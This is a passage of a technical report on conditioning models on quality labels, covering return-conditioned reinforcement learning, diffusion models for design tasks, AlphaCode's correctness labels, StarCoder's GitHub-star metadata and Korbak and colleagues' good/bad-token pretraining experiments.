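For Qbert and Seaquest, Chen and colleagues requested about five times the highest recorded return, so the network had to extrapolate from lower returns, much as it did with invented web addresses. They found that this sometimes works, as in Seaquest. For Breakout and Pong, they requested about the highest recorded return. For one robot, they found that requesting half the expert's return worked better than requesting the full amount, because the robot's records contained weaker attempts.

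The requested score is therefore a setting that has to be tuned, because the model may not achieve it. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, examined models that take two requests, one for reward and one for a safety cost that should stay below a limit. Some models exceeded the requested cost, others stayed needlessly far below it, and some did both at different settings. Wachi and colleagues prove that, under assumptions that include a nearly deterministic environment, the gap between obtained and requested returns consists mainly of a smooth random term of size H²/√n, where H is the number of steps per attempt and n is the number of recorded attempts, so four times as much data roughly halves this term. They recommend adjusting the request after training, using a statistical model that predicts which requests are safe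 to try next.

Lee and colleagues let the model choose its own request. One person can look up a good score for one game, but their model had to play 41 games and needed a sensible target in each. They had the model predict the return from the current screen, before predicting the action. At every step, the software draws a return with a log-probability proportional to

log p(R | history) + κ · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

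where R_low and R_high are the lowest and highest possible returns and κ is 10. The second term favours high returns, by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The first term keeps the request plausible, because a return that the model considers nearly impossible from the current screen stays improbable. The model then acts on the return it has drawn. In effect, the method applies Bayes' rule with a label, "expert", that never appears in training. The developer defines it at the time of use, by declaring expert play to be exponentially more likely at higher returns.

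The largest model, with 200 million parameters, averaged 126% of human performance across the middle half of the games' scores, while the play in its training data averaged 101%. It beat plain imitation in 31 of the 41 games. In several games, its best three attempts also scored higher than the best attempt in the data. Models specialised in a single game still did better. Lee and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost.

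### When the request is met

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when a model that conditions exactly will deliver what the user asks for. Suppose an attempt has H steps and each step pays between 0 and 1. Their theorem has three conditions:

1. Return coverage. From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded attempts earn exactly the requested return.
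2. Near-determinism. In any state, each action has one usual result, and the environment departs from it with probability at most ε.
3. A consistent request. The request falls by exactly the reward received at each step, as it does when Decision Transformer subtracts rewards.

The average return obtained can then fall short of the request by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

The coverage α is the label share of the requested return, so 1/α is the same quantity as the cap 1/p(c). A rarer label allows a larger gain, but in an uncertain environment it also allows a larger shortfall. For example, suppose a task has ten steps and the environment departs from its usual behaviour once in a thousand steps. If a tenth of the attempts earned the requested return, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If only a hundredth did, the bound is 10.2 points, which is more than the maximum score,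 so the theorem guarantees nothing. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show with an example that the bound cannot be improved, apart from constant factors.

When ε is zero, the shortfall is also zero, and the model obtains any return that some recorded attempts earned. Writing text is deterministic in this sense, because adding a given word to a draft always yields the same longer draft, and a fixed scorer always gives the same text the same score. Coverage is therefore the condition to worry about for text. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a network that conditions perfectly. For finite data, Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive a second error bound, which also grows in proportion to 1/α.

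### Good returns that almost nobody earned

Coverage can be extremely poor even in a simple, fully predictable game. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed one in which the first move puts the player on one of two roads. On the better road, the right action earns 1 point per step, but the recorded players choose it only one time in ten. On the worse road, the right action earns half a point, and they choose it half the time. After a wrong action, the player earns no more points.

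Collecting k points on the better road takes k right moves, which has a probability proportional to 0.1ᵏ. Collecting k points on the worse road takes 2k right moves, which has a probability proportional to 0.5²ᵏ, or 0.25ᵏ. For 3 points these figures are 0.001 and about 0.016, so roughly 94% of the recorded attempts that earned 3 points took the worse road. A model asked for 3 points will also take the worse road about 94% of the time.

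Requesting a higher score makes this worse, up to a point. The worse road can yield at most H/2 points in H steps, so a request must exceed H/2 to favour the better road. Fewer than one recorded attempt in 10^(H/2) scores that high. With 20 steps, a developer would need on the order of ten billion attempts to find a single example. The training data can therefore contain every good move many times and still have no score label for an attempt that makes them all in a row.

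The alternative is dynamic programming, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. CQL and most other standard methods build on it. In this game, dynamic programming only needs examples of each of the two actions in each of the four states, so a modest record is enough.

A badly chosen scorer can cause the same trouble. In one simulation, Brandfonbrener and colleagues had a point wander across a plane toward a goal region. Each step in the goal added 1 to the return, and each step in the ring around it subtracted 1. Nearly every recorded walk that reached the goal spent more time in the ring than in the goal, so its return was negative. Return-conditioned models never learned to get a positive return. When the reward instead rose gradually with closeness to the goal, the same models did well.

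### Combining parts of different attempts

A related weakness appears when no single attempt is good from start to finish. Suppose some recorded players start at A and earn nothing. They sometimes pass through B, but always take the wrong turn there. Other players start elsewhere, reach B, take the correct turn and earn 1 point. The best plan from A is to go to B and take the correct turn. Dynamic programming finds this plan because B has a value of 1 and A leads to B.

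A return-conditioned model doesn't find it. None of the attempts that started at A earned 1 point, so the model has no examples to follow when asked for 1 point from A. It does have examples for 0 points, but those are the attempts that took the wrong turn. The return measures a whole attempt, so it doesn't show that the first half of one attempt could be joined to the second half of another. Researchers call the ability to join them stitching. A long memory makes the problem worse, because a model that remembers starting at A has only seen players who started there turn the wrong way.

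In simulations by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a simple return-conditioned network without memory could combine parts of different attempts when the players' usual behaviour already led to the useful junction, but Decision Transformer could not. Both failed when the players' usual behaviour from the starting point led elsewhere. On D4RL's maze tasks, which require combining attempts, dynamic programming did far better than return conditioning. Return conditioning did better on 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, which were already good but too few for dynamic programming to be stable.

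Chen and colleagues had seen some combining of training paths in a toy problem. They trained a model on 1,000 random walks through a network of 20 points and asked for short paths to a goal. The model came close to the shortest possible paths, and 15.8% of the paths it generated did not appear in any training walk. But a thousand random walks cover 20 points thoroughly, and the model sampled a new high return at every point instead of subtracting the rewards received from its first request. The problem remains in general, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "the central limitation" of the approach.

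### Luck in the label

A high return can come from good play or good luck, and the label is the same either way. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a one-move game. One action always pays 1 point. The other two are gambles: one pays 1 point half the time but loses 2.5 points on average, and the other never pays exactly 1 point. The recorded players chose the three actions equally often.

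Among the attempts that earned 1 point, two-thirds took the sure action and one-third won the first gamble. A model asked for 1 point copies these proportions, and its average return is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

The user asked for 1 point, which was available with certainty, and lost a little on average. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. Gamblers who lost are under a different label, so every gamble under the 1-point label is a winning one.

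The problem gets worse when good behaviour is rare. In another example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one slot-machine arm almost always pays and another almost never does, but the recorded players nearly always pull the bad one. If the arms pay 99% and 1% of the time and the players pull the good one once in a hundred tries, each arm produces half of the recorded successes, so a model asked for success pulls the good arm half the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, compared with about 2% for the players, but always pulling the good arm would give 99%.

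Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a perfect network, a requested return can be met reliably if and only if knowing that an attempt earned it gives no information about how the environment's chance events turned out, beyond what the actions already give. The sure payment meets this condition, but winning a gamble does not, because that return reveals how the gamble turned out.

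Their fix, ESPER, groups attempts into clusters and labels each attempt with the average return of its cluster. The clustering is trained so that knowing an attempt's cluster does not help a second network predict what the environment will do next. In the one-move game, a cluster can consist of all the attempts that took the same action. Every attempt that gambled then gets the label −2.5, even if it won, and only attempts that took the sure action get the label 1.

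ESPER earned the full point in that game, where Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 at its best setting. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, ESPER won 81% of games, CQL 70% and Decision Transformer 57%. Giving Decision Transformer 20 times as much data did not change its results. But ESPER needs a decent model of the environment, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings.

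### Better requests at every step

Several later methods address the failure to combine parts of different attempts. Q-learning Decision Transformer relabels the recorded attempts with returns estimated by dynamic programming. Elastic Decision Transformer shortens the history the model sees when the earlier part of an attempt was poor, so that the model can switch to imitating a better one. Reinformer predicts the highest return that the data supports from the current state and uses it as the requested return.

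In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) turned this last idea into a theorem. At each step, the software requests the best return that any recorded attempt went on to earn from the current state, instead of lowering its request by exactly the reward received. They prove that the resulting behaviour is at least as good as that from any consistent request. In their three-step example, the recorded attempts total 75, 80 and 81 points. A consistent request can at best reproduce one of these attempts, while the new rule can earn more by starting as one attempt did and continuing as another did.

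The rule only partly solves the problem in the example of A and B. At B, the best recorded return is 1, so the model now turns right. At A, the best recorded return is still 0, whichever way the players went, so the rule doesn't steer the model toward B, and it gets there only half the time. Liu and colleagues also describe a version that looks several steps ahead when choosing the request. They prove that with enough steps it finds the best behaviour the data supports, which previously required dynamic programming.

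Asking for the highest recorded return can favor lucky actions over good ones. If one action always returns 0.9 and another returns 1 once in a hundred tries and 0 otherwise, the highest recorded return is 1, and it comes only from the second action. ESPER's averaged labels handle that case, but averaging alone does not combine the good parts of separate attempts.

### Design tasks

In some problems the user wants an output better than anything in the data. For example, an engineer may have a list of materials with the temperature at which each becomes superconducting, and want a new material that superconducts at a higher temperature than any of them. Measuring a candidate is expensive, so the method has to work mainly from the list. Researchers call this offline black-box optimisation.

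Krishnamoorthy, Mashkaria and Grover (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization*, treat the design task as conditional generation. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples step by step, until it can turn pure noise into a new example. Their method, DDOM (Denoising Diffusion Optimization Models), gives the network each design's measured score during training, so it learns which designs go with which scores. The trained network then generates designs for a high requested score.

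DDOM keeps the poor designs but pays less attention to them. It sorts the designs into bins by score and weights the training loss in each bin by

w = |B| / (|B| + K) · exp(−|ŷ − y_B| / τ)

where |B| is the number of designs in the bin, y_B the score at its midpoint, ŷ the best score in the data, and K and τ are settings. Bins that are nearly empty or far below the best score count for little. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues chose this over filtering, which they consider wasteful of data.

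DDOM requests the highest score in its data and applies strong guidance, which pushes designs away from the ordinary ones. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues tested a range of requested scores on the Branin function, a standard test problem with two variables and three equally high peaks, generating 256 points per request. The average score followed the requested score closely up to the highest score in the data. Requests above that gave slightly worse points.

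They then removed the best 10% of the data and retrained the model. It still proposed some points that scored above everything left in the data, and it again did best when they requested the highest remaining score. Some of these higher scores are presumably due to scatter, since a few of 256 points with scores centred on the requested one will land above it. Branin also makes it easy to go beyond the data, because the function is smooth and the missing peaks lie next to points that remain.

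Their harder test was Design-Bench, a collection of design problems. The six tasks they used were to design two robot bodies, superconducting materials, two kinds of DNA sequence that should bind to a given protein, and drug molecules. DDOM had the best average rank of the methods they compared, 2.8. Average rank doesn't measure how much the designs improved on the best ones in the data, which is what an engineer would want to know.

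Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization*, give some theory for the case where only a few designs have measured scores. Their method trains on scored and unscored designs and conditions on a high predicted score. They bound how far its designs fall short of the best possible, and the bound nearly matches the best known guarantee for a simpler problem, choosing among options using past records. *Training Diffusion Language Models for Black-Box Optimization* (2026) describes a method that writes designs, scores and instructions as text, so that one diffusion language model can handle different kinds of design.

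Scores beyond the data's range also depend heavily on the scorer, because nobody has measured the new designs. *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) points to documented reliability problems in Design-Bench's scorer for its continuous tasks, which make up three of DDOM's six tasks. It adds that published scores on these tasks, including DDOM's, vary substantially from paper to paper, so results obtained with different software are hard to compare. Scores on the two DNA tasks are more reliable because those tasks have an exact scorer.

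## Labels for code: correctness in AlphaCode, popularity in StarCoder

A computer can check a program by running it on test inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones, so a test suite can assign the "correct" label. The label then depends on what the program does, whereas the style check that Korbak and colleagues applied to Python code measured only how the code was written.

Programming contests produce many correctness labels. A contestant reads a problem with one or two example tests and submits a program, which a server runs on hidden tests under time and memory limits. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system for contest programming, trained on human submissions, many of them from the contest website Codeforces.

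### The labels in AlphaCode

AlphaCode's labels came after pretraining. Li and colleagues first trained models of 0.3 to 41 billion parameters on 715 GB of unlabelled code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their projects. They then fine-tuned the models, which means they continued training on a smaller and more specific dataset of 13,328 contest problems, each with hundreds of submissions. Ordinary words above the problem description gave four labels:

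| Label | During training | When generating programs |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty rating | The problem's own rating | Random, from 800 to 3500 |
| Tags for the type of algorithm, such as "greedy" | The problem's own tags | Random, from the 50 most popular combinations |
| Programming language | The submission's own language | Half Python, half C++ |
| Correctness | Whether the submission was correct | Always "correct" |

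Codeforces shows ratings and tags only after a contest ends, so AlphaCode could not use the true ones for a new problem. Li and colleagues chose ratings and tags at random instead, to make the samples more varied.

The correctness label let Li and colleagues keep failed submissions as training data. Only about 36% of submissions were correct (27% for C++, 47% for Python and 46% for Java), so filtering would have discarded the other 64%. They did remove programs that passed no tests, and then those that passed fewer than a tenth of the remaining tests, so the "incorrect" submissions in the training data were usually partly right.

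AlphaCode's training also included a small extra network that predicted from the model's internal activations whether a submission was correct. This prediction task serves the same purpose as a label placed after the text.

Of the human submissions, 36% were correct, so by Bayes' rule the "correct" label can raise a program's probability by at most a factor of about 2.8 on average, or 1.5 bits. Exact conditioning would still make every program generated under that label correct. The trained models fell far short of this, with fewer than 1% of their samples passing even the example tests. Changing one character can break a program, so the label can only favor features of correct programs that the network can detect.

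### What each label added

Li and colleagues measured the share of problems a model solves when it generates k programs per problem and submits at most ten. A problem counts as solved if any submitted program passes all the hidden tests. To choose which programs to submit, they first discard every program that fails the example tests. The table below gives results for a model with 1 billion parameters on 117 validation problems, with each row adding one change to the row above. They fine-tuned at least three models for each setting and averaged the results.

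| Setting | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ratings, tags or correctness labels | 7.7% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 21.9% |
| + ratings and tags | 6.8% | 13.7% | 19.3% | 22.4% |
| + correctness label and prediction task | 10.6% | 16.6% | 20.2% | 23.2% |
| + GOLD | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| + clustering | 12.2% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 28.4% |

GOLD is a training method that gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, so that the model concentrates on finding one good solution instead of covering all of them.

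Ratings and tags made little difference. The correctness label and its prediction task added 3.8 points at 1,000 samples but 0.8 points at a million. The smaller gain is about one problem out of 117 and within the margin of error. If solve rates rise evenly with each tenfold increase in samples, the earlier model would have needed roughly 3.5 times as many samples to match the result at 1,000 and about twice as many to match it at 100,000. These factors are close to the average cap of 2.8, though the comparison is rough because the cap varies from problem to problem and the prediction task accounts for an unknown part of the gain.

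Changing the label given to the trained model had surprisingly little effect. The model did worse without a correctness label, but not significantly. With the "incorrect" label, it solved fewer problems when limited to ten submissions, but no fewer when it could submit every sample. Li and colleagues suggest that the "incorrect" label may produce more programs that pass the example tests but fail the hidden ones. The wrong programs in the training data were often nearly correct, which would explain this. Much of the label's benefit may therefore have come from training with it rather than from supplying it when generating programs.

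The tags worked mainly by making the samples more varied. With 1,024 samples per problem, the model solved 13.5% of problems when each sample had its own random tags and 13.3% when every sample had the problem's true tags. When all of a problem's samples shared one random set of tags, the rate fell to 11.9%. Random ratings also did about as well as any fixed rating, though a low rating usually worked better than a high one.

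### Drawing more samples and choosing among them

Drawing more samples helped far more than the label did. For the model with the correctness label, going from 1,000 samples to a million raised the solve rate from 10.6% to 23.2%. In the terms of the first section, a thousand times as many samples raises the cap by 10 bits, compared with 1.5 bits for the label. Each tenfold increase in samples raises the solve rate by a roughly constant amount, so further gains take many more samples.

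Drawing more samples helps only if there is a way to select the good ones. When Li and colleagues submitted ten samples chosen at random, the solve rate stayed flat as they drew more. Filtering with the example tests removed more than 99% of the samples, but that could still leave thousands of programs per problem, many of which did the same thing in different ways.

Clustering reduces this duplication. A separate model writes new test inputs without the correct outputs. AlphaCode runs the surviving programs on these inputs and groups the ones that give identical outputs. It then submits one program from each group, starting with the largest. This works because correct programs tend to agree, while wrong ones can fail in many different ways. Clustering added 4.2 points at a million samples and nothing at 1,000. Submitting every sample would still have solved many more problems than submitting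 the ten that clustering chose.

With all these methods, the 41-billion-parameter model solved 34.2% of the validation problems, using a million samples per problem. An AlphaCode system that combined two models ranked in the top 54.3% on average in simulations of ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, with an estimated rating of 1238. It used 7,500 of Google's AI chips to generate samples throughout each contest.

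Later systems have far surpassed AlphaCode. OpenAI's o1 reached a Codeforces rating of 1673, which *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) credits to reinforcement learning. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a pipeline that combines synthetic training data, fine-tuning, rewards for programs that run correctly, and repeated refinement of answers at test time. The paper doesn't list quality labels among the components.

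### What a "correct" label can hide

Most examples labelled "correct" come from easy problems, where the label can help least. Suppose 600 of 1,000 submissions to an easy problem are correct, but only 5 of 100 submissions to a hard one. More than 99% of the "correct" examples then come from the easy problem, where the label can multiply the success rate by at most 1.7. On the hard problem it could multiply the rate by up to 20, but the model has only five correct examples to learn from. AlphaCode's results fell steeply with difficulty, although hard problems would be hard under any label. On newer test problems, the largest model solved 69.5% of the easiest group, 7.8% of those rated 2400 to 2700 and none of the 12 hardest.

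A pass-or-fail label also treats all correct programs alike, so it doesn't make elegant solutions any more common among the correct ones. One Codeforces problem gives a prime number P of at least 5 and asks for two different numbers from 2 to P that leave the same remainder when P is divided by them. A program can search for a pair, but 2 and P − 1 always work, because both leave a remainder of 1. The "correct" label covers both solutions. AlphaCode's algorithm tags separated them to some extent. With the tag "number theory", AlphaCode solved the problem 29 times, 12 of them without a search. With "brute force", it solved the problem 9 times, 3 of them without a search.

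The most serious weakness is that wrong programs can pass the tests. Li and colleagues checked this by hand, reading one accepted solution from their model for each of 50 problems per dataset. On APPS, an earlier collection of programming problems, 60% of these solutions were wrong. On their own dataset, 62% were wrong before they added tests. They generated the new tests by altering existing inputs and kept an altered input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. With the new tests, 4% of accepted solutions were wrong, and another 42% were correct but too slow for the contest's time limits.

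Weak tests are a bigger problem when more samples are drawn. If one wrong program in 100,000 passes the tests, ten samples will almost never include one, but a million will probably include several. Li and colleagues had drawn a million samples per problem for the dataset with the 62% error rate. The accepted solutions to the hardest validation problems are also doubtful. The largest model appeared to solve 31.6% of these problems, twice its rate on the next-hardest group, which Li and colleagues attribute to slow programs that passed the tests and to there being only eight problems.

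The contest sites' verdicts contain errors too. *Codehacks* (2025) describes a study that ran extra random tests on 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 problems and found faulty solutions to 43.1% of the problems. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) collects submissions that passed every test the problem's authors had written but failed on an input that another contestant found. A model trained on such verdicts learns to write some faulty programs when given the label "correct".

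A test suite therefore has two error rates, like any other scorer. *CodeContests+* (2025) measures how often tests accept correct programs and how often they reject wrong ones. It finds that the dataset built for AlphaCode still contained many incorrect tests, and a new suite with a quarter as many tests judged programs more accurately. As in the example from the first section, accepting wrong programs does more damage than rejecting correct ones, because nearly all of a model's programs for a hard problem are wrong.

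### GitHub stars as a label

Unlike contest solutions, most code on GitHub has no hidden tests to check it, so developers often used popularity to pick out good code. GitHub displays how many users have given a star to each repository, the folder that holds a project's files. According to *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* (2024), the GitHub part of a widely used training corpus came from repositories with more than 100 stars, and the training data for the code model PolyCoder came from repositories with at least 50.

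In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this practice for BigCode, an open research collaboration. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on Python, Java and JavaScript code and compared four ways of filtering it. One filter kept only files from repositories with at least five stars, which reduced 268 GB of code to 83 GB. The resulting model was significantly worse at writing code from a description. The other three filters, which removed near-duplicates, files with too many comments and files that the tokenizer handled inefficiently, had only modest effects.

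Every model in the comparison trained on 118 billion tokens, so the filtered one went through its smaller corpus about three times as often and saw less variety. The result therefore doesn't prove that starred code is worse, but it does show that any advantage it had was too small to make up for losing two-thirds of the data. Labeling the code instead of filtering it would avoid that loss.

BigCode's next model, StarCoder, used stars in this way. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) trained its 15.5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, mostly code. Three pieces of metadata could precede a file: the repository's name, the file's name and the number of stars. They sorted the star counts into five groups (0, 1–10, 10–100, 100–1,000 and more than 1,000) so that the model would not learn to rely on exact numbers. They included each piece independently with 20% probability, so about half of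 files had no metadata and the model could also work without it. Unlike AlphaCode's labels, this metadata was present throughout pretraining.

Star counts are a poor measure of code quality because most people star repositories for other reasons. *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018) asked developers why they had starred a repository, and some gave more than one reason. Of those surveyed, 52.5% said they liked the project, 51.1% wanted to find it again later, and 36.7% were using it or had used it. Liking or using a project is some evidence that it is useful, but little evidence that its code is well written. *Understanding the Factors that Impact the Popularity of GitHub Repositories* (2016) points out that a developer may also star a project to keep track of problems found in it. *Sampling Projects in GitHub for MSR Studies* (2021) requires at least ten stars only to keep its dataset manageable,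 and acknowledges that stars are not a good proxy for quality.

Stars also apply to a whole repository, so its best algorithm and its most careless script get the same label. In this respect a star count is more like a web address than a judge model's grade. Stars are also a weak label, because the five-star threshold covers 31% of BigCode's data. Selecting for it could make excellent code at most 3.2 times as common, and only if every excellent file were in a repository that met the threshold. If 40% of the excellent files were in such repositories, excellent code would be 1.3 times as common.

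## Good and bad tokens in pretraining: the 2023 preference experiments and their successors

A star count applies to a whole repository, but Korbak and colleagues labelled each sentence or line of their training text "good" or "bad" from the start of pretraining. They also had a different aim, to train a model that rarely writes insults, private details or untidy code. They compared labelling with four other ways of getting such a model, and with the usual practice of pretraining on everything and correcting the model afterwards.

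### What counted as good

Each model had 124 million parameters, the same size and design as the small version of OpenAI's GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The training data for two tasks, avoiding toxic text and avoiding personal information, came from the Pile, a large public collection of varied documents. The data for the third task, code style, was 1.5 million Python files.

The toxicity scorer was Detoxify, a classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. Korbak and colleagues scored sentences instead of documents because Detoxify was trained on short online comments. The threshold they list, 0.00056, evidently refers to this probability, so a sentence received the "good" token only if Detoxify rated it almost certainly non-toxic.

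The other two scorers are cruder. The personal-information scorer counts email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, but also every name of a person, place or organisation. Only sentences with no detections got the "good" token, so "Paris is the capital of France" would probably not qualify. A model conditioned on this label learns to avoid proper names, and protects privacy only as a side effect. The code scorer checks each line against PEP8, Python's style guide, which covers things like spacing and line length, so a line can pass even if the program it belongs to doesn't work.

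### Five ways to use the scores

Standard pretraining maximises log p(x) for every document x. Filtering changes this to

L(x) = log p(x) if the average score of the segments in x is above t, and 0 otherwise

where a segment is a sentence or line and t is the threshold. Because the rule uses the average, a long harmless document with one abusive sentence stays in, while a mostly abusive one takes its harmless sentences out with it. Strict thresholds also use up a corpus quickly. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) gives figures for C4, a corpus of web pages. Dropping every document with a toxicity score above 0.2 left 85% of the corpus, a threshold of 0.1 left 57%, and 0.05 left 22%.

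Unlikelihood training keeps the bad segments and trains against them:

L(x) = Σ log p(segment | text before) + α · Σ log(1 − p(token | text before))

The first sum runs over the good segments and the second, weighted by α, over every token in the bad ones. The second term penalizes the model for assigning probability to the tokens that appear in bad text. A token with probability 0.9 adds log(0.1), or −2.3, while a token with probability 0.01 adds only −0.01. The penalty therefore falls mostly on predictable words, and even in an abusive sentence many of those are words like "are" and "the". That may be why the method gave such uneven results.

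Two more methods come from reinforcement learning. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's log-probability by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's score and β is a chosen constant. In the toxicity task, R was minus the toxicity probability and β was 1, so the weights ran from 1 for a harmless sentence down to only 0.37 for the most toxic sentence possible. This narrow range may explain why the method reduced toxicity only slightly. Advantage-weighted regression first subtracts the score that the model predicts from R, so a segment counts for more when it scores higher than the model predicted.

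Conditional training, the method this report is about, maximises the probability of labels and segments together:

L(x) = log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …)

Here cᵢ is the "good" or "bad" token in front of segment xᵢ. All the text stays in the corpus at full weight.

### Results on the three tasks

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens from each model and scored them with the scorers that had labelled the training data. To measure general ability, they estimated how far each model's output distribution was from that of GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model, or from that of the related model Codex for code. They acknowledge that this measure favors models trained the way GPT-3 was.

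Conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 with standard pretraining to 0.0011, a factor of about 13. The score was still falling when training ended, and the worst samples improved by a similar factor. No other method beat conditional training on both the scorer's measure and general ability in any of the three tasks. Filtering came closest and produced the tidiest code, but it lost more general ability than any other method on both the personal-information and code tasks. The two weighting methods barely improved the scores and lost a lot of general ability. Unlikelihood training worked well on toxicity but barely helped on the other two tasks.

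Labelling did little damage to what the models learned. After further training on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, the labelled toxicity model averaged 71.4, against 72.1 for the standard one. The labelled personal-information model averaged 72.5, against 72.1 for the standard one. Both differences are within the error margins. The reward-weighted toxicity model scored 58.2, not far above the 53.4 of a network with no pretraining. The labelled models used a less varied vocabulary across their samples, though none came close to repeating itself endlessly.

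Code was the exception. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests, all five methods solved fewer problems than standard pretraining. The tests check whether programs work, which the style scorer does not measure. Only filtering closed the gap, and it did so when each model had 100 attempts per problem. Conditional training made the code tidier, but filtering and both weighting methods matched or beat it on HumanEval.

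### Removing a bad tail

The large drop in toxicity required far less selection than reaching an excellent output would. Conditioning on a label can raise an output's probability by at most a factor of 1/p(c), but it can lower that probability to zero if the output never receives the label. This holds for the "good" token however common it is.

*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) attached toxicity scores to pretraining text, both as raw numbers and as plain-language instructions. To compare this with filtering, it replaced every sample scoring above 0.5, which made up 4.14% of the corpus, with non-toxic samples. A "good" label covering the other 95.86% could raise the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.04, or 0.06 bits, but it could remove all of the toxic text.

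An ordinary scorer is good enough for removing a bad tail, such as toxic text. Suppose 4% of sentences are toxic and the scorer catches 90% of them, so that toxic sentences labeled "good" make up 0.4% of all sentences. If it never flags a harmless sentence, about 0.4% of the sentences labeled "good" are toxic, a tenfold drop. Flagging some harmless sentences by mistake hardly changes that figure, since plenty of harmless ones remain. Reaching a good tail depends instead on how few ordinary documents get the "good" token. In the first section's worked example, wrongly giving it to only 0.5% of them kept excellent output below 2%.

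So the thirteenfold drop doesn't mean that quality improved thirteenfold. Korbak and colleagues set out to remove bad text and did, but they did not test whether a label makes a one-in-ten-thousand output common. They also evaluated the model with the same scorer they used to label the training data, so toxic text that Detoxify missed was labeled "good" and then counted as a success when the model imitated it. On HumanEval, which tested code quality without relying on the training scorer, the label didn't help.

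### A label on every sentence

Sentence labels can select much harder than document labels because the caps of successive labels multiply, as in the first section's example of ten good lines. If a scorer marks the top 10% of sentences, each mark provides 3.3 bits of selection. If the labels in a twenty-sentence passage are independent, the chance that all twenty sentences earn the mark is one in 10²⁰, or 66 bits. Selecting an output that occurs once in ten thousand tries takes only 13.3 bits.

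Good sentences cluster, however, because the same person usually writes the whole document. The selection for the passage is

bits = Σ log₂ (1 / p(cᵢ | everything before sentence i))

so a label that the earlier sentences already made likely adds almost nothing. The table assumes that the first sentence has a 10% chance of a top mark and that each later sentence's chance depends only on the one before it.

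| Chance of a top sentence after a top sentence | Selection over twenty sentences |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 66 bits |
| 50% | 22 bits |
| 80% | 9.4 bits |
| 100% | 3.3 bits |

The true figure for good prose is probably well toward the bottom of the table. Twenty good sentences can also make a bad essay if they contradict one another or repeat the same point, and scoring each sentence separately won't detect this.

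Unlike document labels, sentence labels let a model learn from three excellent sentences in a mediocre article under the right label. The model can then produce them in combinations that no document contained. Return-conditioned models had trouble with this because one score covered the whole attempt.

When generating samples for the toxicity and personal-information tests, the software supplied a single "good" token at the start and then blocked both the "good" and "bad" tokens for the rest of the sample. Only the first sentence had a label in front of it. Later sentences stayed clean, presumably because clean sentences tend to follow clean sentences. In the code task, the model could write a new "good" token before every line, and the software removed these tokens afterwards.

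### Labelling from the start or at the end

Most developers align a model after pretraining. To compare that approach with using labels from the start, Korbak and colleagues took standard models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and switched them to the labelled objective for the rest. On the personal-information task, the model trained with labels from the start scored 0.0013 detections per character, compared with 0.0018 for the model switched at 50% and 0.0023 for the model switched at 90%.

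The paper gives three different token counts for the last figure: 3.3 billion in one sentence, 300 million in the description of the set-up, and 330 million in a figure caption. The 3.3 billion is evidently a slip, because it would be the entire training budget, and a tenth of 3.32 billion is 332 million. The paper also describes early labelling as two to three times as effective as labelling in the last tenth, but the ratio of the two scores is only 1.8.

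Even a tenth of the training budget is a lot for finetuning, since developers usually use about 1% or less. However, the comparison covers only supervised finetuning. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, the method behind most chat assistants, but left it out because their results with it weren't competitive. The experiment therefore shows that, in small models, labels work better when introduced early in training than late, but it can't show that early labels beat a well-tuned version of the methods companies use.

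The 2023 experiments also tested how the models respond to hostile prompts. Over ten rounds, a second language model searched for prompts that bring out the unwanted behaviour. Conditional training scored much better than standard pretraining on toxicity and personal information, by up to a factor of ten on the average prompt. On personal information, the model trained with labels from the start scored as badly after ten rounds as a model with labels added late in training did after one.

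Still, every model's scores kept rising, with no plateau after ten rounds. The most damaging toxicity prompt drew an average score of 0.96 from the standard model and 0.16 from the labelled one. On personal information, the labelled model scored higher, at 0.058 against 0.036 for the standard model, so a label can greatly lower the average risk without improving the worst case.

### From PaLM 2 to harmfulness tags

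Google soon used control tokens for toxicity in a full-scale model, PaLM 2 (2023). According to Korbak and colleagues, Google got good results with tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data. Outsiders can't check how much the tokens contributed. *Dolma* (2024), which surveys how developers prepare training data, notes that Google scored toxicity with its Perspective API but did not disclose the length of text it scored, the threshold it used, or enough about the control tokens for anyone to reproduce the method.

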